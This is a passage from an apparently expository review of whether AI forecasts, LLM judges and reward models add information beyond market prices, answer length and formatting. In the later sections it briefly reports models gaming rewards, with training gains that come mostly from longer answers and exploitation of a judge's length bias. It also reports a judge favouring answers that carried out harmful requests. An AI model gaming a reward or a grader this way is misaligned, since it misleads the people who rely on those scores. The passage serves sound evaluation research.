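### Almost nothing across 25 rounds

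A much larger study found that model forecasts added almost nothing to market prices. Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems, released a preprint in June 2026 on 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. It covers about 371,000 forecasts on market questions, by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. After the correction for small-sample bias, adding a model's forecast to the market price gained 0.0012 nats on average. On the same measure, the average gain for 23 superforecasters was 0.091 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.060 to 0.124. Their forecasts come from July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts.

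The human result indicates that the measure can detect a contribution on questions of this kind. The superforecasters might have answered questions where the price was easier to improve on, so Vaticinus Research also compared both groups on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters gained 0.084 nats and the models lost 0.003. The interval for the difference, from 0.004 to 0.177, barely excludes zero.

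ForecastBench's paired runs, with and without the market price in the prompt, also suggest that model forecasts add almost nothing to the price. With the price, all 17 models moved closer to the market and improved their Brier scores, by a median of 0.033. But the likelihood gain from adding a model's forecast to the market price stayed near zero, at 0.0008 nats when the prompt omitted the price and 0.0028 when it included it, before the bias correction. A useless forecast gains about 0.002 nats on 256 questions, so both figures are about what chance would produce.

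The human estimate is more uncertain than its interval shows. The bias correction is a large-sample approximation, but each superforecaster has only about 28 outcomes, and a logit with two predictors can overfit so few outcomes by more than the correction accounts for. All 23 superforecasters also answered questions from the same set of 56, so a few surprising outcomes could have raised or lowered many of their gains together.

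The main difficulty in interpreting the models' average gain is that many of the 1,256 combinations of setup and round involve old models or bare prompts that nobody would now choose for serious forecasting. If one setup in twenty added 0.02 nats and the rest added nothing, the average would be 0.001, close to what Vaticinus Research found. Estimates of the likelihood gain for single setups are too unreliable to identify the useful ones. Pooling each model's forecasts over all rounds helps somewhat. The highest gain was then 0.013 nats, for Llama 3.1 405B, but this is probably too high because it is the best of many noisy estimates.

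The average includes few systems that run their own searches. Outside teams entered such systems in 13 of the rounds, and the systems gained 0.0040 nats on average. Without their best round, the gain falls to about zero. Vaticinus Research therefore treats it as a hypothesis that research adds more than model size does.

### Saved search results and current markets

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested models that could read search results that could not reveal the outcome. In September 2026 they selected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within two weeks, leaving out any priced below 10% or above 90%. Every two days they queried four search services about each open question and saved the results. After the questions had settled, four models read the saved results in chronological order and made a forecast at each date. All four models had been released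 before the questions opened, and none saw the market price.

| Forecast | Brier score at the last date | Brier score over all dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market price | 0.176 | 0.199 |

Even the blend with 80% of its weight on the market was slightly worse than the market alone. By the formula above, the best weight on the models was about −0.1 at the last date and about 0 over all dates. But only 144 questions had settled, and by a rough calculation, the standard error of the weight is 0.2. These results are therefore compatible with a true weight of 0.2, which is close to the GPT-4 system's weight in 2024.

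Tao and colleagues also examined why the models trailed. The models' average was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that did not. The researchers gave the 111 worst cases to a model that knew the outcomes. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecasters never received as to information they misread. For one album, which sold 61,000 copies in its first week, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

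Simulated trading gave no sign either that the models had information beyond the market price. The researchers simulated buying whichever side a model favored when its forecast differed from the market by more than five points. Selling at the next date lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, including trading costs. Holding to settlement lost 4 to 6 cents, which could be chance. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays very different accounts from founders of forecasting companies, one of whom said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Profits like that would require information beyond the price or extraordinary luck. But founders who lost money have little reason to mention it, so these stories are weak evidence about the typical system.

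### Beating the price and matching superforecasters

An AI that is truly more accurate than the market price must add something to it, even if it only corrects the price's biases. The formula gives such an AI more than half the weight. So one way to look for added information is to check whether any forecaster on ForecastBench beats the price.

Dominus ran this check in August 2026 on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, two were significantly more accurate: a system from Cassi AI, with a Brier score 0.022 better than the price (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast, 0.017 better (p = 0.017).

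With this correction, the best of 527 results needs a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass on its own. Counting all 527 is arguably too strict, because many of the forecasters had no realistic chance of beating the price. But Cassi's result would still fail if only the 90 forecasters that were not clearly worse than the price were counted, because the best result would then need a p-value below about 0.0006.

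Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results deserve attention because others had named Cassi and the superforecasters before this analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been ForecastBench's human comparison since 2024, but weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on market questions, and Dominus tested it largely on the same questions, so a lucky run would have produced both the attention and the low p-value.

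The count of 442 also overstates how many forecasters did worse than the price they saw. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due but scores them against the price on the due date. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price scored 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084, so a forecaster who copied the earlier price would appear to lose to the market by 0.008. Many of the 442 could still improve a blend. The GPT-4 system from 2024 was less accurate than the crowd by 0.030, but it should have received almost a quarter of the weight in a blend of the two.

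The Forecasting Research Institute instead compared AI systems with superforecasters, and in July 2026 it found that they were probably at parity. Cassi's system ranked first overall, and an AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time. The differences in overall accuracy had p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026.

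If two forecasters are equally accurate, B − M is zero, the best weight is one half, and blending them lowers the Brier score by D/4. The gain therefore depends on how much their forecasts differ. An AI that copied the superforecasters exactly would have a D of zero and would not improve their score. If an equally accurate AI differed from them as much as Bridgewater's system differed from prices on open markets, where D was 0.052, an equal blend would lower their Brier score by 0.013.

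Similar reasoning applies to a *Financial Times* test, described by Good Judgment, in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market. According to its explanation for one of these forecasts, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If it generally did so, D was small, and blending its forecasts with the market's could have improved accuracy only a little, even though the two were about equally accurate.

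### Search, and search that reveals the answer

Search has the most direct support among the possible reasons for the disagreement. In Bridgewater's experiment, search turned a model that made the price worse into one that improved on it. Most of the models behind the near-zero average on ForecastBench did little or no research. Models without search know little about current events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which covers 3,000 Polymarket questions, four Claude models that saw only the question scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, compared with about 0.216 for always giving the base rate.

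The models in *ForecastGym* had search results and still added nothing measurable, so access to search is not enough. A separate model planned their queries, up to four per date with at most two follow-ups for each service, and the forecasters read only the text that came back. Bridgewater's agents, by contrast, could keep searching in response to what they found. Search quality also mattered within *ForecastGym*. Changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, while the scores of the four models differed by at most 0.027.

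The positive results may reflect leaked answers, because both the GPT-4 system and Bridgewater's main tests searched for old news after the outcomes were known. Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after settlement, using the search services' filters to exclude later pages. On 60 questions, a model scored 0.137 with one service's filtered results and 0.080 with another's, compared with 0.224 with results saved before settlement (lower is better). These filters can miss leaks because web pages often keep their original date when someone adds the final score or the official figure.

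The Bridgewater researchers estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Removing every response that their detector flagged changed the ForecastBench score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But in a manual check of 502 cases, the detector caught only 16 of 25 real leaks.

To explain the whole gain on liquid markets, leaks would have to give away the outcomes of at least 7 or 8% of the forecasts. If the AI knew an outcome and got a third of the weight, the blend would remove five ninths of the price's squared error on that question, or about 0.06 on average, while the whole gain averages 0.005. With a different model, the researchers found leaks in 17% of searches, affecting 57% of the liquid-market forecasts. If leaks were evenly spread and the number of searches were the same, a rate of 1.65% would affect about 7% of the forecasts. Since many leaks would only hint at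 the outcome, leakage probably does not explain the whole gain, but it could explain a substantial part.

### Liquidity and the choice of questions

AI forecasts should add more to market prices when trading is thin, because fewer people profit from correcting those prices. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, found a pattern consistent with this on 53 Polymarket questions. The models' Brier scores were typically within 0.005 of the market's in the least-traded third of the markets, while the gap was usually above 0.07 in the other two thirds. Each third had only about 18 markets, so the difference could also be due to easier questions in the thinly traded ones.

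Halldórsson also found that equally weighted blends of model forecasts and market prices did worse than the market prices alone, but the test compared median differences in score, which can hide a benefit. For example, if the market says 90%, a blend says 80% and the true probability is 80%, the blend scores better on average. But it scores slightly worse in four cases out of five and much better in the fifth, so the median difference reflects only the small losses. A regression on the price and all the models' forecasts estimated the weights instead of fixing them, but the forecasts were too similar for those estimates to be stable. The regression's simulated profit fell from 9.8 cents per trade to 0.7 cents when each market's forecast came from a regression fitted to the other markets.

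Liquidity cannot explain why the Bridgewater system helped while the ForecastBench models did not. Bridgewater tested markets with substantial trading, while ForecastBench includes thinner markets and Metaculus forecasts, which involve no trading. If liquidity were the main cause, the models should have added more on ForecastBench.

The choice of questions explains somewhat more. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Even perfect knowledge of the outcome would improve on a correct price of 97% by only 0.135 nats on average, compared with 0.693 nats for a price of 50%. Models could therefore add little on average across ForecastBench and still add useful information on the uncertain questions. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) supports this for markets on whether someone will mention a particular word or phrase. Mixing a model's forecast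 with the market probability improved accuracy, and asking the model to evaluate the market probability helped most when that probability was near 50%.

But *ForecastGym* excluded near-certain questions and still found no gain, so an uncertain market is not enough for models to add information. Its overall result may combine questions where the models help with questions where they hurt. On ordinary sports bets, which made up more than half the forecasts, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. A positive weight on the models would be justified there if they typically disagreed with the price by more than about six percentage points. Almost all of the overall gap between the models and the market came from other questions, such as album sales and review scores. A user would do better with separate weights for different kinds of question than with a single weight. *When Do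 Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tests whether past performance can identify when a model will improve an outside forecast.

### Timing and newer models

Halawi and colleagues found on their development questions that GPT-4 did best relative to the crowd early in a question's life. On the test questions this early advantage was slight, with an implied weight on the system of about 0.25 at the first three dates, compared with 0.23 overall. In *ForecastGym*, the market did better at every distance from the event. The time left until an outcome therefore explains little of the disagreement.

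The delay between the price and the forecast could matter more. Vaticinus Research measured what forecasts added to the price shown in the prompts, which was ten days old when forecasts were due. Superforecasters could read the news from those ten days, while most of the models could not. On the human questions, Vaticinus Research puts the superforecasters' median at 0.087 and the price at 0.131. Dominus, using almost the same questions but the price on the due date, puts them at 0.083 and 0.100. The market thus seems to have made up about two thirds of the difference in ten days. The superforecasters still beat the later price, but part of the 0.09 nats they added to the older one probably came from recent news.

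The systems that improved a blend used GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3, both older than the models in *ForecastGym*, so newer models do not explain the positive results. On ForecastBench, the average contribution fell by 0.004 nats a year (95% interval 0.0017 to 0.0078). When models saw only the question, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1. Accuracy relative to people has still improved. According to Wilson, Metaculus's best bots trailed its professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but had almost caught up by summer 2026.

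Forecasters can become more accurate without adding more information to market prices if the prices become more accurate too. Prediction markets grew into a multibillion-dollar industry in 2026, according to Alexander, and some traders now use AI. The Bridgewater researchers warned in 2025 that widely available AI forecasters could make financial markets harder to forecast. Nobody has measured how much this has happened in prediction markets. If traders already run similar models on the same news, a forecast that would have improved on 2024 prices may add nothing to 2026 prices.

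## LLM judges: what they add beyond length, position and style

LLM judges usually add information beyond surface features such as length, but less than their agreement with people suggests, because people and judges both often favor the longer answer. Unlike a market price, length can easily have a negative best weight, which matters for the test.

### The test for pairwise choices

Suppose a person and a judge have both compared answers A and B to the same question. The test is a logit regression of the person's choice:

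ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β₁J + β₂ΔL + β₃ΔF

Here P is the probability that the person chooses A, and J is the judge's log-odds that A is better. ΔL is A's log length minus B's, and ΔF is the difference in a formatting feature, such as the number of phrases in bold. If A is always the answer on the left, the constant α measures people's preference for that side. Added information is the gain in likelihood from including J, and discarded information is the gain from including the surface features in a model that already has J.

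Judges have position biases, so J should be averaged over both orders of the answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both orders raised the judges' mean agreement with the benchmarks' labels from 57.7% to 62.5%.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the closest version of this regression in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, though they don't use the econometric name. They allow for ties and obtain J either from the probabilities a judge assigns to each verdict or from 50 repeated verdicts. *DSArena* (2026) compares people with three judges on 500 pairs of data analyses and accounts for repeated votes on the same pair by resampling whole comparisons.

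### Preference and correctness are different targets

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a similar model to about 115,000 of these votes. They used accuracy scores from 0 to 10, given to each answer by the language model GLM 5.2, instead of a judge's preference. With other features equal, an answer scored 10 beats one scored 7, which is one standard deviation lower, only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues still describe accuracy as the attribute people value most, presumably because very low scores reduce an answer's chance of winning much more.

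Some of the weight on length may reflect accuracy that GLM 5.2's scores missed, which would happen if the scores contain random errors and longer answers tend to be more accurate. But other data also show that length predicts what people like. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature, after controls for the prompt, the model and the position. When length and other features that the study's survey of priorities had not covered were added to a regression that already included several other text measures, the explained variation rose from 22.6% to 25.6%.

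A judge of correctness needs a different weight on length than a judge of human preference. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that on hard questions people may favor an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. Their benchmark therefore takes its labels from exams, puzzles and programming problems with checkable solutions. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each of the 350 pairs, which keeps differences in style small. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a classifier using only length picks the preferred answer 59% of the time on Arena but the correct one only 52% of the time on JudgeBench. Because length carries almost no information about correctness, a weight learned from Arena votes would mislead a judge of correctness.

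### Why the weight on length can be negative

Suppose an answer's quality Q and length L are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the judge's score is J = Q + L. A regression of quality on the judge's score and length fits perfectly, with weights of 1 and −1, because Q = J − L. The judge's score alone explains half the variance in quality, and length alone explains none.

An analyst who first checked whether length predicts quality would drop length and lose half the available information. An analyst who used a one-sided test for positive weights, like Clements and Harvey's for forecasts, would also miss that information and wrongly conclude that the judge encompasses length, so the test has to be two-sided here too.

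If the target is preference, the right weight depends on how much people like length themselves. Let people's preference be H = Q + aL and the judge's score be J = Q + bL + u, where u is random error. A regression of H on J and L gives

weight on J = k, weight on L = a − kb,

where k = V(Q)/(V(Q) + V(u)). This is the share of the judge's variation that reflects quality once length is held fixed.

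If people like length at all, a negative weight on length means that the judge rewards it more than they do. A positive weight could mean that the judge rewards length too little, but it also appears when a and b are equal and the judge makes random errors. With a = b = 1 and k = ½, for example, length gets a weight of ½ even though the judge rewards it exactly as much as people do. For the same reason, the market price kept a positive weight alongside the noisy forecaster that had already used it.

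This ambiguity affects the main result in Maia Polo and colleagues' study. They compared six judges with people on 5,000 Arena questions and on BigGen Bench, where people rate answers from 1 to 5. For all six judges on both datasets, people rated longer answers more favorably than the judge's score implied, so length keeps a positive weight. They conclude that judges favor shorter answers more than people do. However, they assume that a judge's score differs from people's underlying preference only through the measured features, with no random error. On Arena, the estimated gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 (−0.54) and largest for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano (−2.05). Weaker judges would show larger gaps if they make more random errors, but they may also undervalue length more.

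On Arena, all six judges favored bold text more strongly than people did, so bold text gets a negative weight once the judge's score is in the regression. If people like bold text, random error in the judge's score cannot explain the negative weight, because such error pushes the weight up. The gap was similar across judges, so averaging their scores would not remove it.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that the largest improvements in predicting people's ratings came from recalibrating the judge's scores, with no surface features in the model. They found no significant gaps between judges and people on technical questions, but that sample was small.

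### How much a judge adds to length

Correlations are enough to calculate what a judge adds when the target is a numerical human rating. Suppose the judge's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rating, length has a correlation of 0.4 with it, and the score and length have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The judge alone explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance in ratings, and length alone explains 16%. Together they explain

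(0.5² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 0.17/0.64 = 26.6%.

Length alone explains 16% of the variance in the rating, and adding the judge raises this by 10.6 percentage points to 26.6%. The judge alone explains 25%, so length adds 1.6 points to that. Holding length fixed lowers the correlation between judge and rating from 0.5 to 0.35.

The gain from a judge can be expressed as the number of human ratings it saves. Suppose a developer wants the average human rating of a new model's answers. The judge can score 100,000 answers, but people can rate only about 1,000. The rated answers show how human ratings vary with the judge's score. If the rated answers have a higher average judge score than the full set, the developer adjusts the average rating downward. This removes the part of the sampling error that the score predicts, so the number of ratings needed for a given precision falls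 by the share of the variance in human ratings that the score explains.

| Cheap predictor | Variance explained | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 |
| Length | 16% | 840 |
| Judge | 25% | 750 |
| Judge and length | 26.6% | 734 |

The judge seems to save 250 ratings. But counting words saves 160 for free, so adding the judge saves only another 106.

If length were uncorrelated with the target, as it nearly is with correctness on JudgeBench, it would contribute more to the combination. With the other two correlations unchanged, the judge and length together would explain 0.25/0.64 = 39% of the variance, and the developer would need 609 ratings instead of 750. Length would get a negative weight, because it would only serve to remove the judge's bias. Its weight is zero when its correlation with the target is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

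### Limits on the labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study the case where each answer is either right or wrong and the judge marks it right or wrong. They prove that no unbiased method can increase the effective size of a random sample of true labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true labels. This limit holds however many answers the judge marks. A correlation of 0.5 allows a factor of at most 1.33, and a factor of 2 requires a correlation of at least 0.71.

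A high agreement rate does not guarantee a high correlation. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes a random 90% of its answers agrees with the true marks 82% of the time and gets the model's average score right. But the judge's marks have no correlation with the true ones, so using them does not reduce the number of true labels needed.

A better judge might catch every wrong answer but also fail an equal number of right ones. If it agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, the squared correlation is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the value of those labels by 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can at most double the value of the labels.

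In their experiments, the factor was usually lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons of chatbot answers, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, which then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B as well. These models date from 2024, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used, because the limit comes from the gap in accuracy between the judge and the model it evaluates.

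The cap rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, which is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing one or where developers can train a specialized evaluator. Developers can also try to get around the limit by choosing which answers people rate instead of sampling at random. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found that features such as length partly predict which summaries people find easy to rate and language models find hard, so a developer could send more of those to people. But when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately within groups of questions, judges still rarely saved more than a factor of two for the newest models.

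All these factors measure everything the judge's score predicts, including what length would have predicted. In the earlier example, the factor is 1.33 when the judge is used alone but only 840/734 = 1.14 when the judge is added to length.

### Information inside the model that the verdict misses

A judge's verdict is a single word or number, and it may omit useful information from the computation that produced it. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such information, without changing the judge, by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it runs. They measured accuracy, the share of answer pairs on which the probe or the verdict picks the answer that matches the benchmark's label.

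Their main test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The 50 judges had a mean accuracy of 0.456, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even after averaging over both answer orders. A probe on the same judges reached 0.846. It still reached 0.686 when they removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, before fitting it. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 0.507, so overfitting does not explain the result.

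The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 overstates what the probe adds, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 0.799 on this benchmark. The table gives all three scores for six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judges' verdicts, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
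| Arena | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

On RewardBench 2, length alone beats the probe. On Arena, the average judge is barely better than a word count at predicting people's votes, although many of the 50 judges are small models and the best do better. The judges beat length by more on MT-Bench, which shows that they add information there, because verdicts that added nothing to length could not beat the best rule based on length. On LLMBar and RewardBench 2, the verdicts do worse than length but could still add information to it, which only a joint regression could test.

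The probe had no real advantage over the judge's verdicts on JudgeBench or on two tasks in Indian languages where the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. It did slightly worse than the verdicts on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Across the eight benchmarks, its gain over the verdict from a single order tended to be larger where length alone predicts the labels better (rank correlation 0.90). So the probe helps mainly where surface features mislead the judge.

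The score of 0.686 is good evidence that the model's internal state contains information about the better answer beyond the nine measured features. It does not prove that the judge formed a correct opinion and then failed to report it, because the probe learned from human labels which internal signals to combine, and the judge may never have combined them that way. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that one can read the information from the model and that changing the model's internal state changes the verdict, but they do not claim to show that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. A probe fitted on LLMBar failed on RewardBench 2, which suggests that some of what it learned was specific to LLMBar.

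With 256 human labels for each method, a simpler probe reached a mean accuracy of 0.682 across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, compared with 0.617 for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. The comparison omits an easier fix, using the same labels to fit a regression on the verdict and length. That regression would be hard to beat on LLMBar, because length alone scores 0.80 there and the simpler probe scores 0.76.

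### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper showed that this score is easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself, but telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

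Their correction fits a logit to the judge's preferences:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = model term + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + instruction term

P is the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so very large length differences count only slightly more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline model. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The detailed and concise versions had adjusted win rates of 51.6% and 41.9%.

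This regression resembles the pairwise test, but its outcome is the judge's preference rather than a person's. It measures how much length sways the judge and then removes all of that influence. This correction is right only if length should not count at all. If people also prefer longer responses, it removes too much.

Dubois and colleagues compared the result with human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This seems to conflict with Maia Polo and colleagues, who found that people reward length more than the judge's scores imply, even for GPT-4 Turbo. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to their having compared individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole models.

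Both results can be true. Within a typical pair, length may still contain information about people's votes that a noisy judge's ratings don't capture. Between models, differences in length may partly reflect developers' efforts to score well on AlpacaEval, which is a form of selection on a biased score. The models that lost the most places after the correction were open models further trained on preference data, as expected if that training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

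### People and judges compared on the same features

Several recent studies fit one regression to people's choices and another to an LLM judge's, with the same features in both. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12,249 pairs of scientific answers with citations, which 102 researchers had compared. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

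| | More diverse sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The judges seem to give citations more weight than people do, although only the people had access to the cited papers. Part of this difference may come from random variation in people's votes, which would shrink all their effects, so the ratio between effects is more informative. For people, the effect of more citations is about −1.9 times the effect of more diverse sources, and for Skywork it is −1.8 times. Skywork therefore weighs the two features almost exactly as people do, even though it has the most extreme number in the table. By this ratio, Llama, Gemma and Qwen penalize extra citations less than people do.

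The researchers who voted had no significant preference for longer answers (−1.2 points), while Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred them. Telling the judges to disregard length left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged.

Separate regressions can reveal a misplaced weight, as they did for GPT-4o's stock rankings, but they cannot show whether the judge adds information. A judge with a bad length bias might still add a lot to the measured features, and one that weighed every feature as people do might add nothing. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a judge adds information. The content of the answers still helped predict the preferences of the judge Mistral 7B after adjustment for the answers' length and the models that wrote them. Its verdicts therefore depend on more than length, but the test does not establish that the other influences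 on them match people's preferences.

A regression can only include features that somebody thought to measure. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) instead uses a program to find differences between answers, then estimates how those differences affect the preferences of people and judges, with length held fixed. GPT-5.1 sometimes preferred an OpenAI model's answer when people did not. In about a quarter of these cases, that answer had carried out an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing. Correcting for length or formatting would not remove these disagreements.

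### Does controlling for length remove real quality?

Controlling for length can penalize informative answers, because longer answers often contain more information. Hou and colleagues measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the competing answer. People were 4.2 percentage points more likely to prefer an answer with one standard deviation more of this unique content, while length had no clear effect of its own. A regression that includes length but not content would attribute some of the effect of content to length, so subtracting the length effect would also remove some of the value of the content.

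The length correction can also reward bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses of the cut answers to their length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

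A milder version of this problem can arise without manipulation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparison at equal length, so the corrected win rate depends on the assumed shape of the length effect.

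When the target is human preference, the pairwise test avoids a blanket correction because it estimates the weight on length from people's choices. A single weight may still be too crude, since Fradkin and colleagues found that users differ in how much they like longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found that length mattered more for long prompts and controversial topics. If the target is correctness instead, the analyst needs correctness labels, because the analyst cannot tell from human votes how much of the length effect to remove.

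Even with the right labels, a regression on existing answers cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of unmeasured content. An experiment could do this better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where the data lack them. If people and the judge both rated the shorter and longer versions, and some of the longer versions added only padding, the ratings would show how much of the judge's preference for length people share and how much of it rewards padding.

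## Reward models: does the added information survive training?

Reward models usually add information beyond answer length on the answers used to test them. This may no longer be true after developers train another model on the reward model's scores, because training shifts that model's answers toward whatever raises the reward, which may be quality, length or both. Developers therefore need to test the reward model again on the newly trained model's answers.

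### Fitting rewards to human choices

To fit a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that people choose either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. This is the pairwise logit from the previous section with the reward difference as its only predictor.

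Any feature that predicts people's choices improves a reward model's fit, whether or not it relates to quality. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a model that scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher beats chance using length alone.

Length is also easier to learn than correctness. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers ranked by votes. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters favored the longer answer and 57% on the rest. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second rose slowly.

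### A reward based only on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) fitted reward models to three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then trained a small language model with reinforcement learning to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In a second run, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length.

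| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
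| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward models beat the length rule by 6 to 17 points, so they almost certainly added information beyond length. But training on WebGPT hardly used that information. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

Language models chose the winners in the last two rows and may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. The length-only result shows that a win rate of 58% is no evidence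 that the reward model contributed anything beyond length, though the trained models' answers may have been more than just longer.

An older study was more favorable to reward models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fitted a logistic regression to human raters' choices between summaries, with the log ratio of the summaries' lengths and the identity of the model that wrote each one as predictors. The model trained on human feedback beat its supervised baseline at every length.

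### What current reward models add and discard

*WorldPM* comes closest to an encompassing test of recent reward models, which it calls "style control". Its logit predicts which of two answers is better from how they differ in reward and in four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. The table shows the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to about 7,000 human comparisons.

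| Test pairs | Reward alone | Reward and style |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Arena | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Right and wrong solutions to math problems | 70.8% | 71.0% |
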